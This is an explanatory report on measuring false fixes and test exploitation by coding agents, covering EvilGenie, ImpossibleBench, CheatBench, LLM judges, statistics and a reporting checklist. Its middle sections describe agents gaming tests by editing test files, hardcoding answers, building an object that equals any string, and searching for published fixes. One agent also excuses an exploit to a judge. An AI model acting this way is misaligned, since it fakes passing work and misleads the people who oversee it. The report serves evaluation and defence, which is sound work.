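Gabor and colleagues built EvilGenie partly to compare three ways of catching exploits. They took 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming contest problems, and removed 30 per cent of the test cases, up to 10 per problem, without telling the agents. Each agent worked in a folder that held the problem, a solution template, the remaining test cases and the script that runs them, and could edit all of these files.

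The first check flags a program that passes all the visible tests but fails a held-out one. The second flags any change to the test files. The third uses a language model to classify the program as an exploit, a heuristic solution or a legitimate attempt, given the problem and the final program but not the tests or the agent's actions. People then reviewed the flagged cases.

Three agents (Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI) attempted 145 problems with unambiguous tests:

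| Test result | Legitimate attempt | Heuristic solution | Exploit | Deleted the test files afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed all tests | 258 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Passed the visible tests, failed a held-out test | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Failed a visible test | 132 | 25 | 2 | 0 |

*Counts calculated from the published percentages.*

The held-out tests flagged nine programs, but only two were exploits. Four were honest attempts: three used a correct but slow method, and one didn't handle an unusual case. The held-out tests also missed three of the five exploits. In two of these, the agent had hardcoded a few answers and still failed the visible tests. In the third, Gemini CLI had edited the test script, but its program was correct.

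The file check flagged six attempts, all by Gemini CLI. One involved the edited script. In the other five, the agent deleted the test files after passing, apparently to tidy up. The check takes almost no effort to run, so there is no reason to leave it out, but a person still has to check what each flagged change did.

The LLM judge did best. As judges of the attempts by Codex and Claude Code, GPT-5 caught every known exploit on the unambiguous problems and raised one false alarm, while GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 made no errors. But there were only four known exploits to catch, so the true catch rate could be as low as 47 per cent (at the 95 per cent confidence level). Gabor and colleagues only spot-checked the programs that nothing had flagged, so they may have missed some exploits.

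On nine further problems with ambiguous or faulty tests, GPT-5 missed two exploits and raised two false alarms. In both misses, the agent had matched an incorrect test case, and GPT-5 could not tell this from an ordinary mistake without seeing the tests. A judge should therefore see the visible tests as well as the program.

### Why the held-out tests added little

Smith, Motwani, Zhao and their colleagues all learned a great deal from hidden tests when they wanted to know whether programs were wrong. Their results don't contradict EvilGenie, because Gabor and colleagues were instead trying to find out whether the agent had cheated.

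The hidden tests were also weaker in EvilGenie. They were a random sample from the same suite as the visible tests, so they missed the same kinds of errors. Three of Claude Code's heuristic solutions passed every test because the test cases were badly distributed. Most of the bad programs, including 25 of the 31 heuristic solutions, had already failed the visible tests. Of the 276 programs that passed the visible tests, only 9 (3 per cent) failed a hidden one. With Motwani and colleagues' separately generated suites, the figure was 74 per cent.

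Held-out tests still have two advantages over a judge. They are cheap to run, and a misleading comment in the code cannot influence them.

### Tests that contradict the task

An operator can find out how readily an agent exploits tests by giving it tests that no correct solution can pass. In the leap-year task, the operator could change the expected answer for 2023 from false to true. A correct function would then fail, and the agent could pass only by writing one that gives the wrong answer for 2023.

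Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2026) built *ImpossibleBench* by altering the tests for tasks from LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench. In the "one-off" version, a language model changed the expected result of one test. In the "conflicting" version, it kept the original test and added a second with a different expected result. For SWE-bench, they ran the altered tests on the reference fix and on an empty patch, and discarded the alteration if either passed. This removed 8.8 per cent of the one-off versions and 3.4 per cent of the conflicting ones.

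The agents could read and edit the tests and submit up to 10 times. They were told not to edit the tests, and to stop and report any that were faulty. The cheating rate is the share of impossible tasks that an agent passes. GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54 per cent of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9 per cent of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Four other models from 2025 passed between 39 and 70 per cent of the one-off SWE-bench tasks.

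Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests. OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods. In one Django task, where a value had to equal two different strings, GPT-5 defined an object type that compares equal to any string. Other programs counted the test's calls to a function and changed the answer on the second call. A check for edited test files would miss both methods.

#### Access and instructions

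Hiding the tests cut the cheating rate to nearly zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the original tasks. Making the tests read-only restored most of that performance and stopped agents from editing the tests, but it did not stop special-casing or tricks like GPT-5's object. Read-only access is the sensible default for an operator who wants agents to run tests while they work.

The wording of the instructions could matter even more. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 cheated in 92 per cent of cases under a loose instruction and in 1 per cent when told to stop and explain any faulty test. Under the same strict instruction, o3 cheated in 33 per cent of cases. The wording made less difference on SWE-bench, where GPT-5 cheated in 66 per cent of cases under a loose instruction and 54 per cent under a strict one.

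Letting the agent ask for human help was more effective on SWE-bench. Zhong and colleagues let it do so by submitting a fixed phrase, which ended the task. On the conflicting tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54 to 9 per cent and o3's from 49 to 12 per cent. Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. The option slightly lowered scores on the original tasks, which seems an acceptable loss for an agent that reports broken tests.

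#### What a pass on an impossible task means

Some of these passes are closer to disobedience than deception. In a task from scikit-learn, a machine learning library, Claude Sonnet 3.7 fixed the reported fault, noticed that a test was wrong, reversed the test and said so in its summary. The edit broke an explicit instruction, but it might have been welcome without that instruction, and a developer who read the summary would not have been misled.

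An operator cannot use exploit rates on impossible tasks to estimate how many passes on a normal benchmark are exploits, because such broken tasks may be rare in ordinary work. Impossible tasks are more useful for comparing instructions and access settings, and for testing a judge on known exploits.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants exploits in command-line tasks that remain solvable. Software can detect when an agent uses one, so the benchmark needs no judge, but it does not measure how often agents find exploits that nobody planted.

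### How often a judge misses exploits

Zhong and colleagues tested two judges on their collection of known exploits, this time giving them the full record of each attempt. On LiveCodeBench, the judges caught 86 to 89 per cent of the exploits. On SWE-bench, Claude Sonnet 4 caught 42 to 50 per cent and Claude Opus 4 caught 57 to 65 per cent. The good results in EvilGenie therefore do not carry over to large projects.

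Some exploits escaped because the agent gave a plausible reason for them. One Django task was to replace two outdated option names, and the altered test required the old name to take priority over the new one. Claude Opus 4.1 first wrote the correct code. After the test failed, it reversed the priority and justified this as backward compatibility, and the judge accepted the explanation. An operator could run the judge a second time on the task and the patch alone, so that the agent's explanation can't sway it. (The first run still needs the full record, to catch copied answers.)

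False alarms can also outnumber correct flags when exploits are rare. Gabor and colleagues cite a study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which the judge missed 16.7 per cent of exploits and wrongly flagged 4.6 per cent of honest attempts. If 20 of 1,000 attempts are exploits, a judge with these error rates would flag about 17 exploits and 45 honest attempts. Only about a quarter of the flags would be right, so a person has to confirm each one before it counts against a system.

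NIST, the US standards agency, had people confirm every case of successful cheating it reported, but warns that its review tool may have missed others. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests its judge on examples that people have already identified, and treats the cheating rates the judge produces as lower bounds.

### Cheating rates in late 2026

Newer models can still cheat at high rates, but the measured rates depend heavily on the test. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured nine agents on ten kinds of work. Most tasks imply that the agent should work independently and leave a clue to a shortcut, such as a file containing another candidate's answer. Opening that file usually counts as cheating, even if the agent never uses what it reads. The software category presents 20 SWE-Bench Pro tasks as part of a job interview. The agent can access the project's history and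 GitHub, but deliberately looking for the existing fix counts as cheating.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). One agent, for example, freed up disk space by deleting a file that another team was using.

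Three models appear in both sets of results. The Gray Swan figures are those in Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

| Model | CheatBench, all categories (%) | CheatBench, software only (%) | Gray Swan (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11 | 0 | 4.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75 | 5 | 62.8 |
| Grok 4.7 | 78 | 15 | 50.9 |

CheatBench probably gives higher rates than Gray Swan's tracker because in several of its tasks an agent can get the desired result only by cheating. In a jigsaw-counting task, for example, the checker accepts only a planted number of pieces, not the true one. Gray Swan's tracker uses more ordinary tasks and a broader definition of cheating. Its lowest rate is 0.8 per cent, for GPT-6.2 Astra. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Gray Swan thinks the rate should be very close to zero, since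 agents have opportunities to cheat many times a day.

The software column is the most relevant to program repair, and its rates do not follow the overall rates. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.8 Flash have about the same overall rate, but DeepSeek V4 Pro looked for the existing fix in 68 per cent of the software tasks.

A model's cheating rate also depends on its agent software and instructions. When Phan and colleagues moved Muse Spark 1.3 from its developer's agent software to a general-purpose alternative, its average cheating rate rose from 41.6 to 96.6 per cent. Adding "Don't cheat!" to the task cut GPT-6 Astra's overall cheating score from 47.4 to 2.8 per cent, but Gemini 3.8 Flash's only from 74.9 to 58.9 per cent. An operator should therefore measure cheating with the same model, agent software and instructions that the repair system will use.

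### Automatic detectors of false fixes

Some tools try to predict whether a plausible patch is correct without hidden tests or a reference fix. In *Unveiling Practical Shortcomings of Patch Overfitting Detection Techniques*, Williams, Avraam and colleagues tested six of these tools on the mix of patches that repair tools produce in practice. Earlier evaluations had often combined patches from different experiments or added human fixes to balance the datasets.

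The main set contained 819 plausible patches for 92 Java faults. Ten older repair tools produced them, each with the same eight-hour limit, and only 129 were correct. A language model wrote the 170 patches in the second set, and 63 were correct. One detector crashed on about half of the main set, so Williams and colleagues compared the other five.

None of the five tools was good at both keeping correct patches and rejecting false fixes. On the main set, Invalidator, which runs extra checks on the program, kept 92 per cent of the correct patches but rejected only 35 per cent of the false fixes. LLM4PatchCorrect, which uses a language model, rejected 87 per cent of the false fixes but kept only 45 per cent of the correct patches. Both did worse on the second set.

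Williams and colleagues then asked how many patches a developer would have to read to find a correct one. Their baseline is a developer who ignores the detectors and reads patches in random order. If a fault has *N* patches and *K* of them are correct, the chance of finding at least one correct patch among the first *n* is

1 − C(*N* − *K*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. With 10 patches, of which 2 are correct, the developer has to read 8 to have a 95 per cent chance. A detector that keeps both correct patches and three false fixes reduces this to at most 4.

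For 45 faults in the main set, there was at least one correct patch to find:

| Detector | Seconds per patch | Faults where it beat random reading, of 45 | Average number of patches to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static analysis of the code | 7 | 13 | 8.5 |
| LLM4PatchCorrect (language model) | 8 | 11 | 10.4 |
| Invalidator (runs the program) | 186 | 8 | 8.6 |
| Trained classifier | 1 | 7 | 11.3 |
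| FIXCHECK (runs the program) | 70 | 2 | 11.3 |
| Random reading, for a 95% chance | 0 | – | 9.0 |

According to the abstract, random selection outperforms the detectors in 71 to 96 per cent of cases, but these figures include ties. For 16 of the 45 faults, every patch was correct, so no detector could have beaten random selection. On the other 29, random selection matched or beat all five detectors only 5 times (17 per cent), although no single detector beat it on more than 13. The comparison also puts the detectors at a disadvantage, because it assumes that the developer reads every false fix a detector has kept before reaching a correct patch, while random selection only has to give a 95 per cent chance of finding one.

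The detectors are still a poor way to discard patches. LLM4PatchCorrect rejected every correct patch for 21 of the 45 faults. For half the faults, reading at most three random patches gave a 95 per cent chance of finding a correct one, so there was often little work to save. A detector might be more useful for a large pool of patches, where it could set the reading order without removing any. A wrong prediction would then waste the reader's time but not lose the correct patch.

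### Proof against a specification

A verifier tries to prove that code satisfies a formal specification for every valid input, whereas the tool that Zemín and colleagues used only searched for violations. For the leap-year function, the specification is

result = true ⇔ (4 divides *y* and 100 does not) or 400 divides *y*

for every year *y* from 1 upwards. A successful proof covers 2100, 2200 and every other year, so it rules out all the false fixes that a finite test suite might miss.

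Nilizadeh, Leavens and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring True Test Overfitting in Dynamic Automated Program Repair using Formal Methods*, used this approach on patches from seven repair tools for Java. They started from programs that already had formal specifications and ran a verifier on each patched version. About 59 per cent of the patches were correct, a much higher share than in most of the studies of older tools described earlier. But the programs were different, and small programs with complete specifications are probably easier to repair than large projects.

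A proof shows only that a patch meets its specification, so an incomplete specification can let a bad patch through. Gabor and colleagues recount that GenProg once "repaired" a sorting program by making it return an empty list, because the check required only that the output be in order. A full specification would also require the output to contain the same items as the input. A verifier can fail to find a proof for a correct patch, so a failed proof attempt should lead to further review rather than automatic rejection.

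Few projects have formal specifications, and writing one can take longer than the repair. A specification for the leap-year function would essentially repeat the function itself. Proof is therefore best for small pieces of code where a fault would do serious harm, especially when the requirement is easier to state than the code is to write.

### Review by people

Only someone who knows the project can judge whether a patch is ready to merge. In *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), METR gave 18 real tasks from large open-source projects to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent passed the developers' tests on 38 per cent of the tasks, but on review, none of the passing patches was ready to merge because of problems such as missing tests, missing documentation and poor code quality. METR estimated that a developer would need another 20 to 30 minutes to finish each one, about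 a third of the time the whole task would take by hand.

In METR's larger follow-up, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 patches by agents from 2024 and 2025. They also reviewed fixes that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68 per cent of those. This shows how much reviewers vary, so METR adjusted the agents' results to account for it. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the benchmark's tests.

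Maintainers also reject working code because of its style or structure, so their rejection of half of the patches does not mean that half were false fixes. Unlike human contributors, the agents also had no chance to respond to comments. An operator should have reviewers record separately whether a patch fails to fix the fault, breaks something else or only needs tidying. Including some of the developers' own fixes, unlabelled, shows how strict the reviewers are.

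Review is also slow and, as the PatchDiff study showed, often inconclusive.

### An order for a small budget

An operator who cannot afford every check can start with the cheapest and use the results to decide what people should read:

1. **Compare the files.** For every patch, check the test files, scripts and settings against the frozen copies. This takes seconds, and a person needs to look only at the differences.
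2. **Search the record of the agent's actions.** A simple script can look for visits to code-hosting sites, searches of the project's later history, and attempts to reach the hidden tests. It can also compare the patch with the published fix, although two independent one-line repairs may well be identical.
3. **Run a judge on the patches that passed.** Give it the task, the patch, the visible tests and the record. Failed patches can wait, because an exploit that fails does not raise the score.
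4. **Read every flagged patch and a random sample of the others.** Suppose 200 patches pass and the judge flags 15. A person reads those 15 and 30 of the other 185. If 3 of the 30 turn out to be exploits or false fixes, there are probably about 18 among the 185, so the judge is missing more than it could have caught.
5. **Ask maintainers to review a smaller sample.** This is worth paying for if the patches will go into a real project, but not if the only question is whether they fix the fault.

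Impossible tasks should be run separately from this sequence of checks. A few dozen are enough to roughly test a new model, instruction or judge. Formal proof can be reserved for critical code, and automatic detectors can be reserved for faults that have too many patches to read by hand.

If there is money for only one check after the first two, someone who knows the code should read about 30 randomly chosen patches that passed. They may notice a problem that nobody thought to describe in an LLM judge's prompt.

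## Computing and reporting the result

The operator now has a verdict on every patch. Different measures calculated from these verdicts can rank the systems differently, so a useful result includes several measures, each with the counts used to calculate it.

### Five measures and their denominators

| Measure | Calculation | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible share | Faults with a plausible patch ÷ all faults attempted | How often does the system return a patch? |
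| Fixed share | Faults with a correct patch ÷ all faults attempted | How often does it repair the fault? |
| Overfitting rate | Plausible patches that fail the hidden tests ÷ all plausible patches | How often does a returned patch fail tests that the system never saw? |
| Visible-hidden gap | Pass rate on visible tests − pass rate on hidden tests, averaged over programs | How much worse do the programs do on the hidden tests? |
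| Retention | Correct patches that pass the hidden tests ÷ all correct patches | How often do the hidden tests accept a good patch? |

Hidden tests pass some incorrect patches and fail some correct ones, so the overfitting rate only approximates the false-fix rate, the share of plausible patches that are incorrect.

*Countdown-Code* gives a good reason to calculate the hacking rate only over programs that pass the visible tests. If every attempt counted, a model that failed all the visible tests would have a hacking rate of zero. The share of faults fixed belongs next to the overfitting rate, because that rate can be low when a system patches only easy faults.

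The overfitting rate and the average gap can also rank two sets of patches in opposite orders. If three of ten plausible patches each fail half of their hidden tests, the overfitting rate is 30 per cent and the average gap is 15 points. If five of ten each fail a tenth, the overfitting rate is 50 per cent and the average gap is 5 points.

Filtering often raises the success rate but reduces the number of bugs fixed. *Abstain and Validate* (Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) describes two filters added to a repair agent at Google. One uses the bug report to skip bugs that the agent will probably fail to fix. The other runs existing tests on each finished patch and has a language model judge it. On 174 bugs reported by people, single attempts passed a held-out test 11 per cent of the time without the filters. With the strictest filters, the success rate was 53 per cent, but only 12 bugs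 still had a patch. With one patch per bug, that would mean about 6 successes instead of about 20.

A better model can increase both the number of repairs and the share of false fixes. With GPT-3.5, the repair system in *PracRepair* (2026) found a plausible patch for 332 Java bugs and a correct one for 275. With GPT-4o, it found a plausible patch for 413 and a correct one for 333. GPT-4o led to 58 more correct repairs, but the share of plausibly patched bugs with no correct patch rose from 17 to 19 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

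### An invented evaluation of two time limits

The evaluation in this example is invented. A repair tool attempts 200 faults, spending up to eight hours on each and stopping at the first plausible patch. The operator also uses the records to work out what the tool would have returned with a one-hour limit. Reviewers examine every patch that fails the hidden tests and decide whether the failure is a false rejection.

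| | One hour | Eight hours | Added after the first hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible patches | 80 | 120 | 40 |
| Patches that fail the hidden tests | 24 | 54 | 30 |
| False rejections among these | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Confirmed false fixes | 20 | 48 | 28 |
| Apparently correct patches | 60 | 72 | 12 |
| Overfitting rate | 30% | 45% | 75% |
| Observed false-fix rate | 25% | 40% | 70% |

With the longer limit, the plausible share rises from 40 to 60 per cent, the apparent fixed share from 30 to 36 per cent, and the observed false-fix rate from 25 to 40 per cent. The seven extra hours add 12 apparently correct patches and 28 false ones.

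The tool returns the same patches under both limits for the 80 faults it patched within an hour, so the whole increase comes from the 40 faults it patched later.

This check on shared tasks is worth repeating whenever two rates have different denominators. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Claude Fable 5 broke the rules on 73 per cent of the 49 tasks it passed, and Claude Fable 5.1 did so on 11 per cent of the 36 it passed. A model that stops exploiting a task may fail it instead, which removes the task from the denominator. On the 36 tasks that both models passed, Fable 5's rate was 67 per cent, so the change of tasks explains only about 7 points of the drop.

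### Confidence intervals

The usual textbook interval, *p* ± 1.96 √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), is unreliable for small samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) points out that it shrinks to nothing as the rate approaches 0 or 1. If none of 20 patches fails, for example, it runs from 0 to 0. The Wilson interval avoids this:

( *p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z* √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²) ) ) ÷ ( 1 + *z*²/*n* )

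Here *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of patches, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. With no failures in 20 patches, the interval runs from 0 to 16 per cent.

In the invented evaluation, the Wilson interval for the observed false-fix rate is 17 to 35 per cent at one hour and 32 to 49 per cent at eight. The overlap between these intervals does not mean the difference is due to chance. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns against judging overlap by eye and recommends an interval for the difference. Since both results include the same 80 patches, the cleanest comparison is between those 80 and the 40 later ones. The later patches are clearly worse. Their false-fix rate is 70 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for the first 80, and the interval for this 45-point difference is 26 to 59 points.

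Two separate searches need a different comparison, because the longer one can miss faults that the shorter one repaired. Suppose it misses 15 such faults but correctly repairs 27 that the shorter one missed. The net gain is still 12 faults, or 6 points, but its confidence interval (by the Bonett–Price method for paired results) runs from −0.4 to 12.3 points. The exact McNemar test uses only the 42 faults that exactly one search correctly repaired. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) uses this test because such counts can be small. If the two searches were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 27 to 15 would occur 9 per cent of the time.

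All these intervals assume that the faults are independent and that nobody used the hidden set to develop the tool. Operators comparing many systems may prefer a full statistical model. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) shows how to separate the sources of variation and estimate how hard each task is.

An interval can also leave out an important source of error. METR divided agents' acceptance rates by 68 per cent, the rate at which maintainers accepted the developers' own fixes, so a raw score of 34 per cent became 50 per cent. The 68 per cent figure came from only 47 fixes, which gives it an interval of 54 to 80 per cent. This uncertainty alone could put the adjusted score between 43 and 63 per cent, and METR states that its error bars do not include it.

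### Correcting for false fixes that the tests miss

So far, the invented evaluation has counted every patch that passed the hidden tests as correct. Suppose the operator has tried the hidden suite on 50 known false fixes and it caught 40, a catch rate of 80 per cent. Then

estimated false fixes = confirmed false fixes ÷ catch rate

| | One hour | Eight hours | Added after the first hour |
|---|---|---|---|
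| Estimated false fixes | 25 | 60 | 35 |
| Estimated correct patches | 55 | 60 | 5 |
| Estimated false-fix rate | 31% | 50% | 88% |
| Estimated fixed share | 27.5% | 30% | – |
| Retention | 51 of 55 (93%) | 54 of 60 (90%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |

The correction cuts the benefit of the longer search from 12 correct patches to 5.

If nobody has reviewed the failures, the operator can use a more general formula:

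false-fix rate = (overfitting rate − false rejection rate) ÷ (catch rate − false rejection rate)

The false rejection rate is 100 per cent minus retention. For the one-hour results, the formula gives (30 − 7.3) ÷ (80 − 7.3), or 31 per cent again. It comes from medical screening. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to language-model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* and derive an interval that allows for uncertainty in the catch rate. With 50 known false fixes, the interval runs from 21 to 47 per cent for one hour and from 39 to 65 per cent for eight hours.

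A single catch rate may not be accurate for both sets of patches. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example in which two models answered biology questions. One model was 4.8 points more accurate than the other, but a language-model judge scored it 12.7 points lower. Correcting both scores with the same error rates widened that gap to 33 points, because the judge was much less reliable on the more accurate model's answers. Fiedler therefore recommends measuring the judge's error rates separately for each model.

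The same problem could change the conclusion about the seven extra hours. If the hidden suite catches 90 per cent of the late false fixes, about 9 of the 40 late patches are correct. At 80 per cent, 5 are correct, and at 70 per cent, none are. The trial with 50 known false fixes doesn't show which rate is right, because its interval is 67 to 89 per cent. But only 10 of the late patches passed the hidden tests, so a person could read them all.

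The correction is least useful when a weak check finds nothing, because zero divided by any catch rate is still zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) makes this point about a language-model judge that caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of defect. If a hidden suite with the same catch rate found no false fixes among 80 patches, the true rate of false fixes could still be as high as 23 per cent.

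### Which time limit is better?

The answer depends on how much harm a false fix does. If each correct patch is again worth 1, the net values are:

| Cost of a false fix | Observed counts: one hour | Observed counts: eight hours | Corrected counts: one hour | Corrected counts: eight hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 58.0 | **67.2** | 52.5 | **54.0** |
| 0.3 | 54.0 | **57.6** | **47.5** | 42.0 |
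| 0.5 | **50.0** | 48.0 | **42.5** | 30.0 |
| 3 | **0.0** | −72.0 | **−20.0** | −120.0 |

*The better time limit in bold.*

The longer limit is better only if the harm of a false fix, relative to the benefit of a correct one, is less than the ratio of extra correct patches to extra false ones. With the observed counts, that ratio is 12 ÷ 28, or 0.43. After the correction, it is 5 ÷ 35, or 0.14.

The penalty for a false patch would be 0.3 if a correct patch saves a developer an hour and a reviewer needs 18 minutes to recognise and reject a false one. At that penalty, an operator who skipped the correction would choose the wrong limit. If false patches reach users, the penalty could easily be 3 or more, and neither limit would then be worthwhile without a further check on the patches.

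Machine time also matters. The 80 faults that never got a patch each took the full seven extra hours, for a total of 560 machine-hours, or at least 112 for each additional correct patch.

### Why published rates disagree

Wu and colleagues, whose November 2026 audit supplied several of the comparisons in earlier sections, examined 33 primary studies of patch correctness. They recorded five things about each one:

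- where the tests came from and who or what could see them
- which behaviour the tests covered
- where the expected results came from
- how reliably the tests ran
- how people settled disputed verdicts

They do not add these up into a quality score, because strength in one area does not make up for weakness in another.

They then worked through four comparisons where similar-looking rates measure different things. In one, a study led by Xuan-Bach Le used generated tests to identify false fixes in 51 of 189 patches (27 per cent), while Ye and colleagues' tests detected 274 of 381 false fixes (72 per cent). The 189 patches included correct ones, which a test should not reject, while people had already labelled all 381 as false fixes. The two percentages therefore cannot show which method detects a larger share of false fixes.

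The most useful comparison for an operator is between evaluations of PATCH-SIM, a filter that examines how a patch changes the program's execution. In its first evaluation, it rejected 62 of 110 incorrect patches and kept all 29 correct ones. A later study found that it rejected 3 of 10 correct patches. Another found that, across ten repair tools, the filter reduced the number of correct top-ranked patches from 176 to 127. The good results on one collection of patches did not carry over to another, and counting the bugs repaired revealed a loss that the first evaluation had not shown.

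The other two comparisons concern the SWEPatchTest and PatchDiff results described earlier. In both, the rate depends on which patches the study included.

Studies outside the audit show the same problem. *The Art of Repair* (2025) inspected 3,298 plausible patches by hand and found that only 131 (4 per cent) overfitted, compared with 74 per cent in Motwani and colleagues' study. Each of its 12 models could write up to 10 patches per problem for each strategy, so easy problems probably supplied a large share of the correct patches. In *Done, But Still Working* (2026), hidden tests failed in about 30 per cent of the runs where a coding agent had passed a recognisable test of its own. This figure is not comparable with the invented tool's one-hour overfitting rate, although the two match, because the agent chose its own tests.

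Wu and colleagues state several limits. They coded the studies without independent raters, so they cannot say how often other readers would agree with their coding. This matters less for the four comparisons, since anyone can check those counts against the original studies. The team also searched for particular kinds of evaluation instead of surveying the whole field, and did not rerun any repair system. Many of the studies share benchmarks, so similar findings are not always independent confirmation.

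### A reporting checklist

Even well-documented evaluations leave out basic facts. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) gave its highest score among agent benchmarks to AgentBench, whose paper did not report the random seed, the evaluation date, the number of tokens used, or the monetary cost. A report also needs to record the scaffold, which is the software around the model. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026), changing the scaffold altered token use by up to 40-fold and the pass rate by at most 8 points.

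The checklist below draws on Wu and colleagues' proposed minimum record, which nobody has yet tested in practice. The right-hand column shows how the operator of the invented evaluation might fill it in.

| Item | What to report | Invented evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Number and source of the faults; any changes to their descriptions | 200 past faults; no changes |
| Repair system | Model, surrounding software, versions and network access | Tool version 2.3; no network access |
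| Tests and who saw them | Source of each suite; whether the system or its developers saw the content or results, and when | Visible: the projects' own tests. Hidden: written separately, with content and results withheld until the search ended |
| Budget and stopping rule | Time, candidates and tokens allowed; how the system chooses the patch it returns | Eight hours per fault; first plausible patch; results also given for one hour |
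| Evaluator version | Hash of the environment; machine settings; treatment of timeouts and missing results | Version 1.0, frozen throughout; timeouts count as failures |
| Hidden-set queries | Number of earlier uses by anyone, and what each revealed | None before the final evaluation |
| Counts at every step | Faults attempted, plausible patches, hidden-test failures and confirmed false fixes, with intervals for the rates | 200, 120, 54 and 48; observed false-fix rate 40% (32 to 49%) |
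| Errors of the hidden tests | Catch rate and retention, with counts | 40 of 50 known false fixes caught; estimated retention 54 of 60 |
| Disputed cases | Failures reviewed, overturned and left undecided; disagreements between reviewers | 54 reviewed, 6 overturned, none undecided; reviewers disagreed on 5 |
| Validation cost | Machine and staff time for each check; false fixes found and correct patches lost | Hidden tests: 60 machine-hours. Review: 18 hours. Together they confirmed 48 false fixes and restored 6 correct patches |
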